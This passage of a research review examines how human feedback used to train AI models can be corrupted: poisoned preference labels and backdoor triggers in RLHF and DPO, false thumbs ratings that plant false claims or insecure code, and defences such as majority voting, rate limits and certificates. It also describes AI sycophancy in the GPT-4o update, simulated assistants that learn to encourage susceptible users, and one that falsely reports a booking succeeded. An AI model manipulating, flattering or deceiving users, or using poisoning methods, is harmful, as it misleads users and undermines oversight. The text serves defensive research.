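To measure reviewers' reliability, researchers would have to know which requests should be refused. They could plant test items in ordinary work and randomize whether each appears early or late in a session. Several people should label the items beforehand, so that a reviewer's mistake isn't confused with a reasonable disagreement. Researchers should also randomly vary the number of requests per session, since people who choose long sessions may differ from those who choose short ones.

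The study would need to record refusals of harmless actions as well as approvals of harmful ones. A reviewer who approves more actions of both kinds may have become worse at telling them apart, or may be more willing to approve. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues separate these effects and think their specialists mainly became less willing to recall women as a session went on. If an agent's reviewer becomes more willing to approve, the rules about when to refuse might need to change, while a loss of judgement would be a better reason to limit the session.

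Researchers could test whether the number of reviews is the right measure of workload by recording the time per decision, the length of breaks and the difficulty of each request. They should also have people review agents working on the reviewers' own projects, since Anthropic's testers did not do this.

To reliably distinguish a 60% chance of catching a harmful action from a 50% chance, such a study would need roughly 385 planted items early in sessions and another 385 late in them. Researchers could run fewer sessions by planting more items in each, but reviewers who saw a harmful request every few minutes would start looking for them, and the study would no longer measure how they normally review.

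## Poisoned preference labels in model training

A preference label records which of two model answers a person judged better. Developers train language models on many thousands of these labels, so someone who supplies false ones can change how the finished model behaves. The evidence comes from mathematical theory and from experiments in which researchers altered public collections of labels. In one of the earliest experiments, about 200 false labels corrupted the model that scores answers, but corrupting the model that writes them took about ten times as many.

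### From a label to a trained model

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, divide RLHF into four steps:

1. The developer trains a language model on example conversations so that it can answer users in a sensible form.
2. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give the chosen answers higher scores than the rejected ones.
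4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to earn higher scores.

In step 4, the reward model scores the answers in place of human raters, so an error it learned from step 2 can affect answers to prompts that no rater saw.

To connect scores with labels, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

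Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers, and the formula depends only on their difference. If the scores are equal, the formula gives A a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 0.85 for A raises that chance to 70%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the collected labels as probable as possible. If 70 out of 100 labels favour A, the best-fitting lead is about 0.85. False labels for B reduce that lead, and enough of them give B the higher score.

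Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It uses the same formula, but scores each answer by how much more likely the language model has become to write it since this stage of training began. Training on the labels therefore adjusts the language model directly, in a single step.

### Why the number of false labels can matter more than their share

Suppose honest raters prefer A to B 70% of the time, and an attacker adds false labels for B. If the false labels make up a share f of the total, A receives 0.7 × (1 − f) of all labels. A tie requires:

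0.7 × (1 − f) = 0.5, so f = 1 − 0.5 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 29%

With 100 honest labels, the attacker would have to add 40 false ones. An attacker who can reverse existing labels would have to reverse only 20, because each reversal takes a vote from A and gives it to B.

The 29% share applies only to the labels on that question, so a few false votes can be enough. Suppose 20 honest raters have compared two answers to an unusual question, and they split 14 to 6 in favour of A. Eight false votes produce a tie, and a ninth puts B ahead. If the dataset also holds a million labels on other subjects, the eight votes are about 0.0008% of the whole, but the other labels do not offset them.

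Real reward models learn from similar questions instead of keeping a separate tally for each one, so honest labels on those questions can partly offset the false ones. The arithmetic is most accurate when little else in the dataset resembles the question.

An attacker can create that situation deliberately with a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular signal. The attacker puts the signal in the prompts that carry the false labels. Honest raters hardly ever use the signal, so their labels contain almost no evidence about how the model should behave when it appears.

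The best experimental evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data comes from training data other than preference labels. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes from scratch on text that included poisoned documents. With 250 poisoned documents, all the models learned to produce gibberish in response to a signal, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. A hundred poisoned documents had no reliable effect.

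Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained existing models on example answers to harmful requests. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how often the attack worked. But in both tests the attacker wrote the text that the model learned to imitate, whereas a rater usually only chooses between model-written answers, so 250 isn't necessarily the number of false preference labels an attacker needs.

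Rando and Tramèr's results weakly suggest the opposite. Two rounds of the final training stage with 3% of the data poisoned produced a less effective backdoor than one round with 5%, even though the model processed more poisoned prompts in total. They took this as a sign that the poisoned share matters more than the total number of poisoned prompts. However, the second round repeated the same prompts, both clean and poisoned, so the experiment did not test adding new false labels to a larger dataset.

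In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) calculated theoretical limits on how many false comparisons an attacker must add to make a model adopt a chosen behaviour. These limits depend partly on how many honest comparisons the dataset already holds and how well they fit the attacker's goal. More honest data should therefore help against an attacker who wants to change a common judgement, but it may do very little against one who targets a rare question or uses a hidden signal.

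### What the experiments changed and measured

Rando and Tramèr simulated a malicious rater who wanted to plant a backdoor that would make a model comply with harmful requests. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used an attack called RankPoison to make a model write longer answers, which can cost customers more because many providers charge by length. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tried to make models mention a chosen company, politician or political issue. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tried to damage a reward model's judgement of safety while leaving its other judgements intact.

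| Experiment | What the attacker could do | Data changed | Model | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Write prompts and label the answers | 0.5% | Reward models based on LLaMA-2 7B and 13B | Accuracy on prompts with the signal fell from 75% to 44% |
| Rando and Tramèr | Write prompts and label the answers | 5% | Final LLaMA-2 7B and 13B models | The backdoor started to work on new prompts |
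| Wang and colleagues | Search the dataset and reverse selected labels | 5% | Final LLaMA-7B model | Answers were longer than the clean model's on 73% of prompts |
| Fu and colleagues | Change prompts and rewrite the preferred answers | 3% | 22 models trained with DPO | Mentions of the target rose by between less than 1 and 82 percentage points, averaged over four targets |
| Shi and colleagues | Inspect the dataset and a reward model, and reverse selected labels | 0.5% to 5% | Reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B | Safety score fell from 92.3 to 83.1 at 0.5%, and to 71.8 at 5% |

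(7B means seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.)

After Rando and Tramèr trained a reward model on data that included just 212 poisoned conversations, its accuracy was 44% when the signal was present, meaning it scored the harmful answer higher more than half the time. On ordinary prompts its accuracy didn't fall, even when they poisoned 10% of the data, so a developer who tested the model in the usual way would not have noticed the problem.

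The final model was harder to corrupt. The backdoor appeared only when the attacker poisoned about 2,100 conversations, although 3% of the data was enough if the attack targeted a single harmful topic. In step 4 the attacker can't label the new answers, so the attack depends on the reward model passing on what it learned from the false labels. It also depends on the developer reusing the attacker's prompts in that step. Rando and Tramèr suggest that the final model is also harder to corrupt because RLHF already has to cope with raters who often disagree.

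They thought that 5% might be impractical for a real attacker. If a company has 200 raters who do equal amounts of work, one dishonest rater supplies 0.5% of the labels, and ten supply 5%. One person could therefore plausibly corrupt the reward model, but corrupting the final model would probably require a group, or one person with many accounts.

#### Random and selected labels

False labels are far more effective when they all push in the same direction. Shi and colleagues also reversed 5% of the labels at random, and the smaller reward model's safety score stayed at about 93. Reversing the same number of carefully selected labels cut it to 71.8. Random reversals mostly weaken honest preferences without overturning them. For example, reversing 5% of all labels at random would shrink a 70% preference for A only to 68%.

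Rando and Tramèr also picked conversations at random, but their attack worked because each false label came with the same signal, so hundreds of labels taught the reward model the same thing. Choosing the most harmful conversations instead of random ones made little difference.

The attack in *SAFER* damaged the reward model's safety but did little damage outside it. The model's score for ordinary chat rose from 89.4 to 91.3 after the researchers reversed 5% of the labels. They chose the labels with a tool that breaks down a reward model's internal activity into features people can interpret, such as one associated with harmful or discriminatory content. A simpler method, based only on the reward model's scores, also damaged safety but cut the chat score to 57.5, which a developer would be much more likely to notice.

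The average answer from Wang and colleagues' model grew from 63 to 86 tokens (short pieces of text). They emphasise that the model remained safe, and the reward model's accuracy on safety fell by only about one percentage point. But a separate classifier rated 9.9% of the final model's answers harmful, up from 7.4%. Random selection caused a larger rise, though a developer who cared about safety would still want to know about this one.

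The Bradley-Terry formula helps explain why an attacker can select labels in advance. If a model gives A a probability P of being preferred to B, a label for A pushes the model towards A with strength 1 − P, and a label for B pushes it towards B with strength P. Reversing a label from A to B removes the first push and adds the second, so the total change is always 1, whatever the model has learned so far. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) uses this property in a simplified form of DPO to find small sets of labels worth reversing.

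*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) starts from a set of malicious labels and looks for another set that flips fewer labels but produces the same reward model. The shares in the table may therefore be higher than an efficient attacker would need.

But selecting labels this way takes more access than an ordinary rater has. The attacker must be able to see the whole dataset and change other people's labels, as an employee of the developer or the publisher of a dataset might. Shi and colleagues tested only reward models, and Rando and Tramèr found the final model much harder to corrupt than the reward model. We therefore can't infer from a nine-point drop in a reward model's safety score how many more harmful answers users would see.

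#### Differences between models

In *PoisonBench*, larger models were not consistently more or less vulnerable to attack. The same attack had almost no effect on one model with 9 billion parameters and a very large effect on another with 14 billion. In the Llama-2 family, the average effect fell from 67 points in the 7B model to 12 in the 13B model, while in the Qwen-2.5 family it rose from 31 points in the 7B model to 78 in the 14B model. Fu and colleagues think differences in the models' earlier training and design are a likely cause, but they didn't isolate a specific one.

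Their attacker could write the answers that the model learned to prefer, which makes the attack easier than one that only reverses labels. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) likewise studied an attacker who adds new comparisons, 2,000 in one dataset. Such an attacker has to get text into the dataset, so a company is less exposed if its raters can choose only between its own model's answers.

It isn't clear whether omitting the reward model makes poisoning easier. DPO removes the stage at which Rando and Tramèr's attack lost much of its strength. But Nika and colleagues' theory suggests that when an attacker wants a drastic change, DPO keeps the model closer to its original behaviour than RLHF does. Their calculations assume simple models and an attacker who knows everything about the training.

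A later DPO experiment shows that a model can learn a false preference without consistently acting on it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the comparisons rewarded unrequested negative opinions about AI. On new prompts, the trained models expressed such opinions more often, but less often than their learned preferences would suggest.

The largest model in the table's experiments has 32 billion parameters, and most are much smaller. We can't assume that the same shares of poisoned data would work on the larger models that companies now sell.

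### Whether anyone has attacked a real labelling process

These are experiments on public datasets, not reports of attacks on a company's labelling process. Rando and Tramèr edited an existing dataset from Anthropic because hiring raters and repeating the whole process would have cost too much. In a live process, the raters would see answers from the model under attack, and an attacker could adjust to what the model had learned.

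An attacker could plausibly get the access that such an attack requires. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get training data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but they describe the practical feasibility as "less well studied". Fu and colleagues note that a model's owner usually doesn't know the full history of its preference data, some of which comes from other companies' language models. A developer may also add ratings from ordinary users or stored approvals of an agent's actions, so some of the data may come from people it didn't hire.

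An attack could also be hard to discover afterwards. A model with a backdoor behaves normally in most tests, and a false label on a close comparison looks like an honest difference of opinion. The lack of known cases would therefore be only weak evidence that companies' labels are clean.

### Defences and the weaknesses they address

Rando and Tramèr used a dataset in which the same person wrote each prompt and ranked the answers, and they assumed that nobody checked the labels. A company can change both conditions, and most of the measures below need no new technology.

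| Defence | Weakness it addresses | How an attacker might still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Several raters per item | One person decides each label | Target close comparisons or control several raters |
| Questions with known answers | Nobody checks whether raters are careful or honest | Answer honestly except on selected items |
| Limits on one rater's influence | One person can supply many labels | Use many accounts |
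| Detection of suspect labels | False labels stay in the dataset unnoticed | Reverse labels on nearly equal answers |
| Certified robustness | Tests cover only known attacks | Exceed the assumed limits |

Having several raters answer each question protects best against malicious raters when the honest ones agree. Suppose 5% of a company's raters are malicious, and the company picks three at random for each question and takes the majority's choice. Two or more of the three will be malicious only about 0.7% of the time. When one is malicious, the two honest raters will usually outvote that person if the harmful answer is obviously worse.

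Majority voting gives less protection when the comparison is close. If honest raters choose A 70% of the time, a group of three will favour B in about 22% of cases. If one of the three always votes for B, this rises to 51%. The company also has to pay for three judgements instead of one, though it could save money by using extra raters only for rare or safety-related questions, where a few votes can decide the outcome.

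Rando and Tramèr mention a cheaper change, which is to have one person write the prompt and another rank the answers. This would block their simulated attacker, who had to do both, but not a rater who prefers longer answers or favours a particular company.

Questions with known answers work like planted test items in an approval queue and are good at catching raters who click at random. But an attacker who lies about one subject can answer them all correctly unless they happen to cover that subject. They are very unlikely to cover a backdoor, because the company would have to include a signal it doesn't know about.

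Limiting how many labels each rater can submit raises the number of people an attacker needs. With a maximum of 50 labels each, it would take five raters to supply the 212 poisoned conversations that corrupted Rando and Tramèr's reward model, and 43 to supply the roughly 2,100 that corrupted the final model. On the rare question with 20 honest votes, an attacker would need eight people to force a tie if each person had one vote. The limit depends on the company's identity checks, since one person with 43 accounts would get around it.

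#### Finding suspect labels

To find the false labels in a safety dataset, the developer has to look for labels that don't fit the answers, such as one that marks an unsafe answer as better than a safe one. Searching for harmful text won't find them, because honest raters also write harmful prompts to teach the model to refuse such requests.

Shi and colleagues also used their method for this purpose, removing the comparisons that seemed to contribute least to safety. Removing 4% of the data raised the safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 for the smaller reward model and from 94.9 to 96.5 for the larger one, and removing more brought no further gain. These are modest improvements on data with ordinary mistakes. Shi and colleagues didn't test whether the method finds labels that an attacker has deliberately reversed.

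An attacker can also make reversed labels hard to detect by choosing comparisons between answers of similar quality, where the reversed label looks reasonable. Both RankPoison and one of the attacks in *PoisonBench* favour such comparisons. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* reports that earlier studies found existing defences gave only limited protection against reversed labels.

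A developer that can't find the false labels can try to make training less sensitive to them. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions of DPO designed to tolerate a limited number of reversed labels, even when an attacker chooses which labels to reverse.

#### What a certificate guarantees

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no attack within stated limits can cause more than a certain amount of harm, whereas testing a defence against known attacks shows only that those attacks fail.

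If 20 honest raters split 14 to 6 on the rare question and the majority decides, an attacker who adds up to seven votes can't change the result, whatever the attacker knows and whenever the votes arrive. But this guarantee assumes that the 20 raters are honest and that there are no more than seven false votes, and it provides no way to check either assumption.

Proving a limit on the effect of poisoning is much harder for a model that learns from a stream of feedback, because an attacker can watch the model change and adapt. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, developed such proofs, called certificates, for this case. They assume that each new piece of data has a fixed chance of being poisoned and that the attacker can choose only data within a certain range. They calculate an upper limit on the model's average long-run error and use it to choose training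 settings that lower it.

In tests by Bose and colleagues, the chance that a piece of data was poisoned ranged from 1% to 5%, and none of the simulated attacks did more damage than the certificate allowed. They also applied the method to a small linear reward model, which scored answers for helpfulness and correctness by adding up weighted features of each answer. They leave deep neural networks, the kind developers use for RLHF, to future work.

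Even a valid certificate can allow serious harm. The upper limit may be too high to be reassuring, and the guarantee no longer applies if the attacker supplies more data than the developer assumed. A limit on average error also does little to prevent errors in rare cases. If one prompt in 100,000 concerns the question with 20 honest votes, a reward model could get that question wrong every time and its average error would hardly change.

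## User ratings of deployed assistants

Many chatbots put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and some companies train later versions of the model on these ratings. Anyone with an account can press the buttons, so an attacker doesn't need a job as a rater or access to the training data. In one experiment, 200 poisoned examples made a small model choose false statements far more often in multiple-choice tests, though it rarely repeated them when asked open questions. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable. The company partly blamed ratings from ordinary users, and no attacker was involved.

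### How a rating reaches the model

A company can use ratings in at least four ways:

- It can train the assistant directly on the rated answers.
- It can train a second model to predict which answers users will like, and use the predictions as one of several reward signals.
- It can use the same predictions to pick the best of several candidate answers, and train the assistant on the winners.
- It can compare the ratings of an old and a new model when deciding whether to release the new one.

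The last use doesn't change a model, but it can put a worse one in front of every user.

A thumbs rating concerns a single answer, whereas a preference label compares two. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) is a training method for single rated answers. For each one, it adjusts the model to reduce this quantity:

loss = 1 − σ(f × β × (r − z))

- **f** is the rating, +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down.
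- **r** is the score that DPO also uses, based on how much more likely the model has become to write this answer. If it has become twice as likely, r is about 0.69.
- **z** measures how far the model as a whole has drifted from its starting point.
- **β** sets how strongly training reacts, and **σ** converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write answers that got a thumbs-up and less likely to write answers that got a thumbs-down. The loss has no term for whether an answer is true or who rated it, so a thumbs-up on a false answer counts as much as a thumbs-up on a true one.

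The user chooses the prompt and the rating, but the model writes the answer. Users therefore have less power than the attackers in *PoisonBench*, who wrote the answers that the model learned to prefer. But users still have a lot of influence over the answers they rate, because they can ask a chatbot to say almost anything.

### Planting false claims with prompts and ratings

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested what an attacker could do with that influence. Their simulated user wrote prompts that the model sometimes answered falsely and sometimes truthfully, then approved the false answers and disapproved the true ones. The model had to give the false answer some of the time, so that the user could approve it, but not every time, because training would then have little left to change.

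The researchers mixed 200 poisoned examples with 1,800 from a public dataset, which stood in for honest users' feedback. They used KTO to train Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and checked the results on a second model of the same size, Qwen 2.5-7B. They then questioned the model without the attacker's wording, as another user would. In the main test, the model had to choose between a true and a false statement.

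| False content and how it entered training | False option chosen before | False option chosen after |
|---|---|---|
| Invented creature, prompts and ratings only | 5% | 51% |
| Invented creature, with the target question added to the prompts | 5% | 65% |
| Invented creature, attacker writes the training examples | 5% | 97% |
| False financial news, prompts and ratings only | 34% | 81% |

The model's score on a short general-knowledge test barely changed, so a company that relied on such a test would not have noticed anything wrong.

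The attack was much weaker on open questions, which are what people usually ask a chatbot. When asked what the invented creature was, or how the stock market was doing, the model went back to its earlier answers, even when 40% of a 5,000-example dataset was poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, 16% of its answers were false. An attacker who could write the training examples needed only 200 of them to get false answers to 93% of open questions. Write access to the data therefore matters far more than the multiple-choice results suggest.

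Insecure code was the exception. Hillel and colleagues rewarded code that doesn't check whether a website is genuine, which lets an eavesdropper intercept the data. With 200 poisoned examples, the model wrote this flaw into 60% of its solutions to open coding problems. They suggest that the model could already write the code both ways, so training only had to make the insecure version more likely, whereas a false fact has to override what the model has already learned. If they are right, attackers who can only rate answers are most dangerous when they reinforce bad behavior the model already shows.

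The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. The clean examples were about other topics and did little to contradict the false ones, as with the rare question in the preference-label arithmetic.

The training method also mattered. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the poisoned option gained only 11% over the untrained model in the multiple-choice test, and 5% of open answers were false. The multiple-choice effect is several times smaller than KTO's, although Hillel and colleagues call DPO's effects "comparable" to KTO's.

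### What the experiment leaves open about commercial assistants

Hillel and colleagues assembled the ratings in this experiment themselves instead of collecting them from users of a real product, and they trained the model on all of them. A company may discard most ratings, combine the rest with other reward signals, or never train on them. The researchers acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate, and they told major providers about the attack.

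The researchers tried their prompts on GPT-5, which gave the false answer 43% of the time. An attacker could therefore get a commercial model to write a false answer and then approve it, but the researchers couldn't test whether that approval would change the model, because they had no way to train it.

The experiment also didn't test anything close to commercial scale. In its most diluted attack, false ratings made up about 1% of the data. If a company trained on ten million ratings, 100 false ones would be 0.001%. The results on counts and shares suggest that dilution might offer less protection than one would hope, but two models with 7 billion parameters are not enough to establish this.

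Honest users might also undo some of the damage. If a new version of an assistant falsely told people that the market had crashed, many would notice and give it a thumbs-down. They are much less likely to notice a missing security check in code that runs.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

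By Sunday the company could see something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI published two explanations of the sycophancy in its GPT-4o update. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A post on its community forum, also titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), dates that explanation to 29 April. In the second, on 2 May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, including some to memory and to how fresh the training data was, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

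OpenAI says it gave too much weight to ratings from ordinary users, who pressed the button under answers they liked, so this was not an attack. The assessment was early, and OpenAI didn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. But it is good evidence that ordinary ratings can help skew a model that, by OpenAI's count, 500 million people used every week.

Having many users offered no protection. Accidental button presses, like randomly reversed labels, do little harm. But if most people slightly prefer to be agreed with, collecting more ratings only teaches the model that preference more reliably.

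#### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI's standard behaviour tests of the model generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new model and compares their reactions with other users' reactions. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

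The A/B test was a poor check on this mistake. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company had just trained the model to improve. A model that had learned to flatter people would pass the test because of the flattery.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B results look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In its first account, it promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when collecting and using feedback. It didn't promise to stop training on ratings. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

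### Why honest ratings mislead

Meta's developers found several of those ways while building social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), their report on 15 versions of the model, describes what went wrong when they trained models to predict thumbs-up ratings:

- Users rarely approve a clarifying question, but they do approve the final answer, so the predictions favoured long answers over asking what the user meant.
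- Users often press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people say thank you and goodnight, so the predictions favoured flattery.
- Some activities, such as romantic role-play, have a different balance of positive and negative ratings from others, such as making images. A model could therefore predict the rating from the activity without judging the answer.
- A user who was already pleased tended to stay pleased, so the predictions depended too much on earlier messages.

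None of these users was dishonest or careless. Meta's developers decided to use the predictions only as extra scores for ranking candidate answers, not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. They had already seen the effects of too much optimisation in one release, when a reward model trained on user conversations scored the new version's answers higher 70.7% of the time, but one measure of how much people used the chatbot fell by 2.9%.

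Users also give feedback in their next message, such as "great job" or "that's wrong". Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied such comments in two public collections of conversations in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In one collection, many users who praised the model were trying to get it to do something harmful, and used praise to encourage it to continue. A company that simply trained on praised answers would be rewarding the model for giving in to these users.

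Liu and colleagues then had a stronger model rewrite the answers users had complained about, and trained a model on the rewrites. This helped on short, carefully written test questions but not on longer and more complex ones. Some of the noise came from errors in identifying feedback. When a language model searched whole conversations, 61% of the messages it marked as feedback were correct, and it found 36% of those that people had identified. Thumbs ratings don't have this problem because each button press is explicitly a rating.

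*WildReward* (2026), which builds a reward model from one of the same collections, reports that users often react badly when a model correctly refuses a sensitive request, so it treats complaints in such conversations as noise. In Liu and colleagues' data, refusals made up less than 3% of answers and were about equally common before praise and before complaints. Angry reactions to refusals therefore can't explain most negative feedback, though they could still do damage if a company used them to train how a model handles dangerous subjects.

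### Models that learn whom to flatter

GPT-4o became more agreeable with users in general, so the change was easy to notice. A model could also learn to flatter only the people who reward it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced this behaviour in a simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with KTO on ratings from simulated users. In most settings, Llama-3-8B-Instruct also simulated the users.

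In one setting, simulated users told the assistant about a temptation, such as drugs or theft. Most approved of sensible advice, but a small group approved when the assistant encouraged them to give in. Even when this group was only 2% of users, the trained model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A simplified example shows why training rewards this. Suppose each user gives a thumbs-up only to the kind of answer they prefer.

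| What the assistant does | Share of answers with a thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 2% |
| Gives everyone sensible advice | 98% |
| Encourages the 2% and advises the rest sensibly | 100% |

A company that looked only at the average would see ratings rise from 98% to 100% and conclude that the model had improved slightly. The result resembles a backdoor that is triggered by a type of user, although nobody planted the backdoor. Williams and colleagues point out that some users might also give harmful feedback on purpose.

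With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, even though its behaviour had changed. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

The researchers also used a second model to filter out harmful conversations before training, which helped in some settings. In another setting, the booking system failed when the assistant tried to book a ticket, and the assistant trained without the filter learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. Adding the filter stopped the lying, but the assistant learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

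Williams and colleagues studied only simulated users, and made some of them unrealistically easy to exploit. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues provide some evidence from real users. They applied automated classifiers to more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated. Some conversations had a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, for example because Claude agreed that people were persecuting the user. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

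Users rated conversations well below average when they had sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, but above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings can therefore reveal harm that users recognise, but users may rate a harmful conversation highly if they don't notice the harm.

This doesn't prove that users preferred the harmful answers. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues also didn't show that Claude had learned from these ratings to treat anyone differently.

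### Defences for open ratings

Hillel and colleagues didn't test any defences, so the case for most of these measures rests on reasoning about how the attack works.

#### Limits per account

A company can limit how many ratings from each account it uses in training. The limit should apply to each subject separately, because an attacker needs many ratings on one subject. If the company used at most five ratings per account on any subject, the attacker who used 100 poisoned examples about financial news would need 20 accounts.

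An attacker can easily create twenty free accounts. The limit works better if the company counts only accounts that have existed for a while or belong to paying customers, but then it hears less from new users and from people who can't pay.

#### Detection of coordinated accounts

Twenty accounts with the same goal leave a pattern because they ask about the same unusual subject and approve the same claim, perhaps in similar words and within a few days. But an attacker can spread the ratings out and reword the prompts, and rewording did not weaken the attack in Hillel and colleagues' experiment.

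The attacker has a harder time hiding the source of the false claim, because they can't write the model's answers and have to put the claim in the prompt. A company could exclude ratings of answers that mostly repeat what the user supplied. This would also exclude some honest ratings of translations and edited text, but the company could check those separately.

Honest users can also look coordinated. When an update breaks something, thousands of people complain about it on the same day. A system that automatically deleted sudden bursts of similar ratings would delete a useful warning that something had broken. It would be safer to keep such ratings out of training until someone has looked at them.

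#### Delayed use

Waiting a few weeks before training on ratings gives a company time to find fake accounts. It also leaves time for users to change their minds and for false claims, such as a prediction of a market crash, to be proved wrong. The company could ask some users again whether the advice had helped, which would fit OpenAI's promise to consider long-term satisfaction.

Delaying the use of feedback lets it go out of date. In *CharacterFlywheel*, a reward model trained on comparisons collected up to mid-November 2024 agreed with 62% of the comparisons in the late December batch, while one whose training included that batch agreed with 74%. Those labels came from paid annotators, but users' ratings probably age similarly. A patient attacker can also wait out the delay.

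#### Factual checks that ignore ratings

A thumbs-up is evidence that someone liked an answer, so it should not cause a false answer to be treated as true. Before training on an approved answer, a company can compare its claims with a trusted source and run its code through a security scanner. These steps could have stopped the poisoned examples in *LLM Hypnosis*, since market prices are public and the missing security check is easy to detect.

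The booking experiment shows the limits of this approach. Checking the booking system's records would expose a false claim that the user has a ticket. But "Are you sure you want to travel in this weather?" contains nothing false, and a filter for errors or obvious harm will miss it.

#### Tests before release

Tests of a new model need to measure something other than whether users like it. They also need to cover the right subjects, because general tests missed both the false claims in *LLM Hypnosis* and the targeted encouragement in Williams and colleagues' simulation.

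One way to choose the subjects is to train two versions of the model, one with the ratings and one without, and look for prompts where their answers differ most. Reviewers can then read those answers without knowing which version wrote them. To find targeted behaviour, testers should send the same request with different descriptions of the user. Williams and colleagues similarly recommend inspecting suspicious answers to the kinds of prompts the model saw in training. This costs more than a standard test, but it lets reviewers examine what the ratings changed.

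### What a company loses by discounting ratings

A company could avoid most of these problems by ignoring ratings, but it would also miss the genuine complaints that users make with the same buttons. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ratings had helped to cause the problem with the April update, but they may also have helped OpenAI to notice it, since user feedback was among the signals it was monitoring when it realised that the update was a mistake.

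Strict filters would harm small groups of users most. Meta's chatbots often answered in English when people wrote in Hindi. The developers found these failures in user conversations and collected extra training data, which reduced the error rate from 75% to 1.5% on a set of difficult cases. If a few dozen speakers of a less common language all reported such a fault, their reports could look very much like those from the attacker's 20 accounts, because both would come from a few people who agree completely about an unusual subject.

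Automatic judges may not be able to replace these users. Liu and colleagues compared answers that a model had rewritten to address a complaint with new answers that the same model wrote without seeing the complaint. A reward model preferred the rewritten answer 48% of the time when it was shown the complaint, but only 19% of the time when it wasn't. The rewritten answers may have been worse in other ways, but without the complaint, the reward model also couldn't credit them for fixing the problem. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) makes a similar claim in its title.

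A company can keep most of this information by treating complaints and approvals differently. When a user gives an answer a thumbs-down, the company can have someone investigate what went wrong, then train on a correction it has checked. Thumbs-up ratings need more caution because they reward flattery and attackers use them to reinforce false claims. Attackers could still submit more false complaints than the investigators can read, but the model wouldn't change unless someone accepted one.

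## Agents that learn from approvals, dismissals and corrections

A system can learn from people's decisions to approve an agent's action, dismiss an alert or correct a mistake. Unlike pressing thumbs-up, which people know is a rating, these decisions are usually just part of getting through their work. If a tired reviewer approves a bad action and the system records the approval as a success, the mistake can influence what the agent does next. The evidence covers only parts of this process, and none of it involves a known attack. It comes from companies' accounts of their own products, experiments on agent memory, and nine years of changes to a public collection of security rules.

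### How a tired approval becomes a lesson

Mitchell and colleagues propose a loop that runs roughly as follows:

1. An overseer who is tired or has lost track of the work approves a plan quickly because the explanation reads well.
2. The system counts the approval as evidence that the plan was good.
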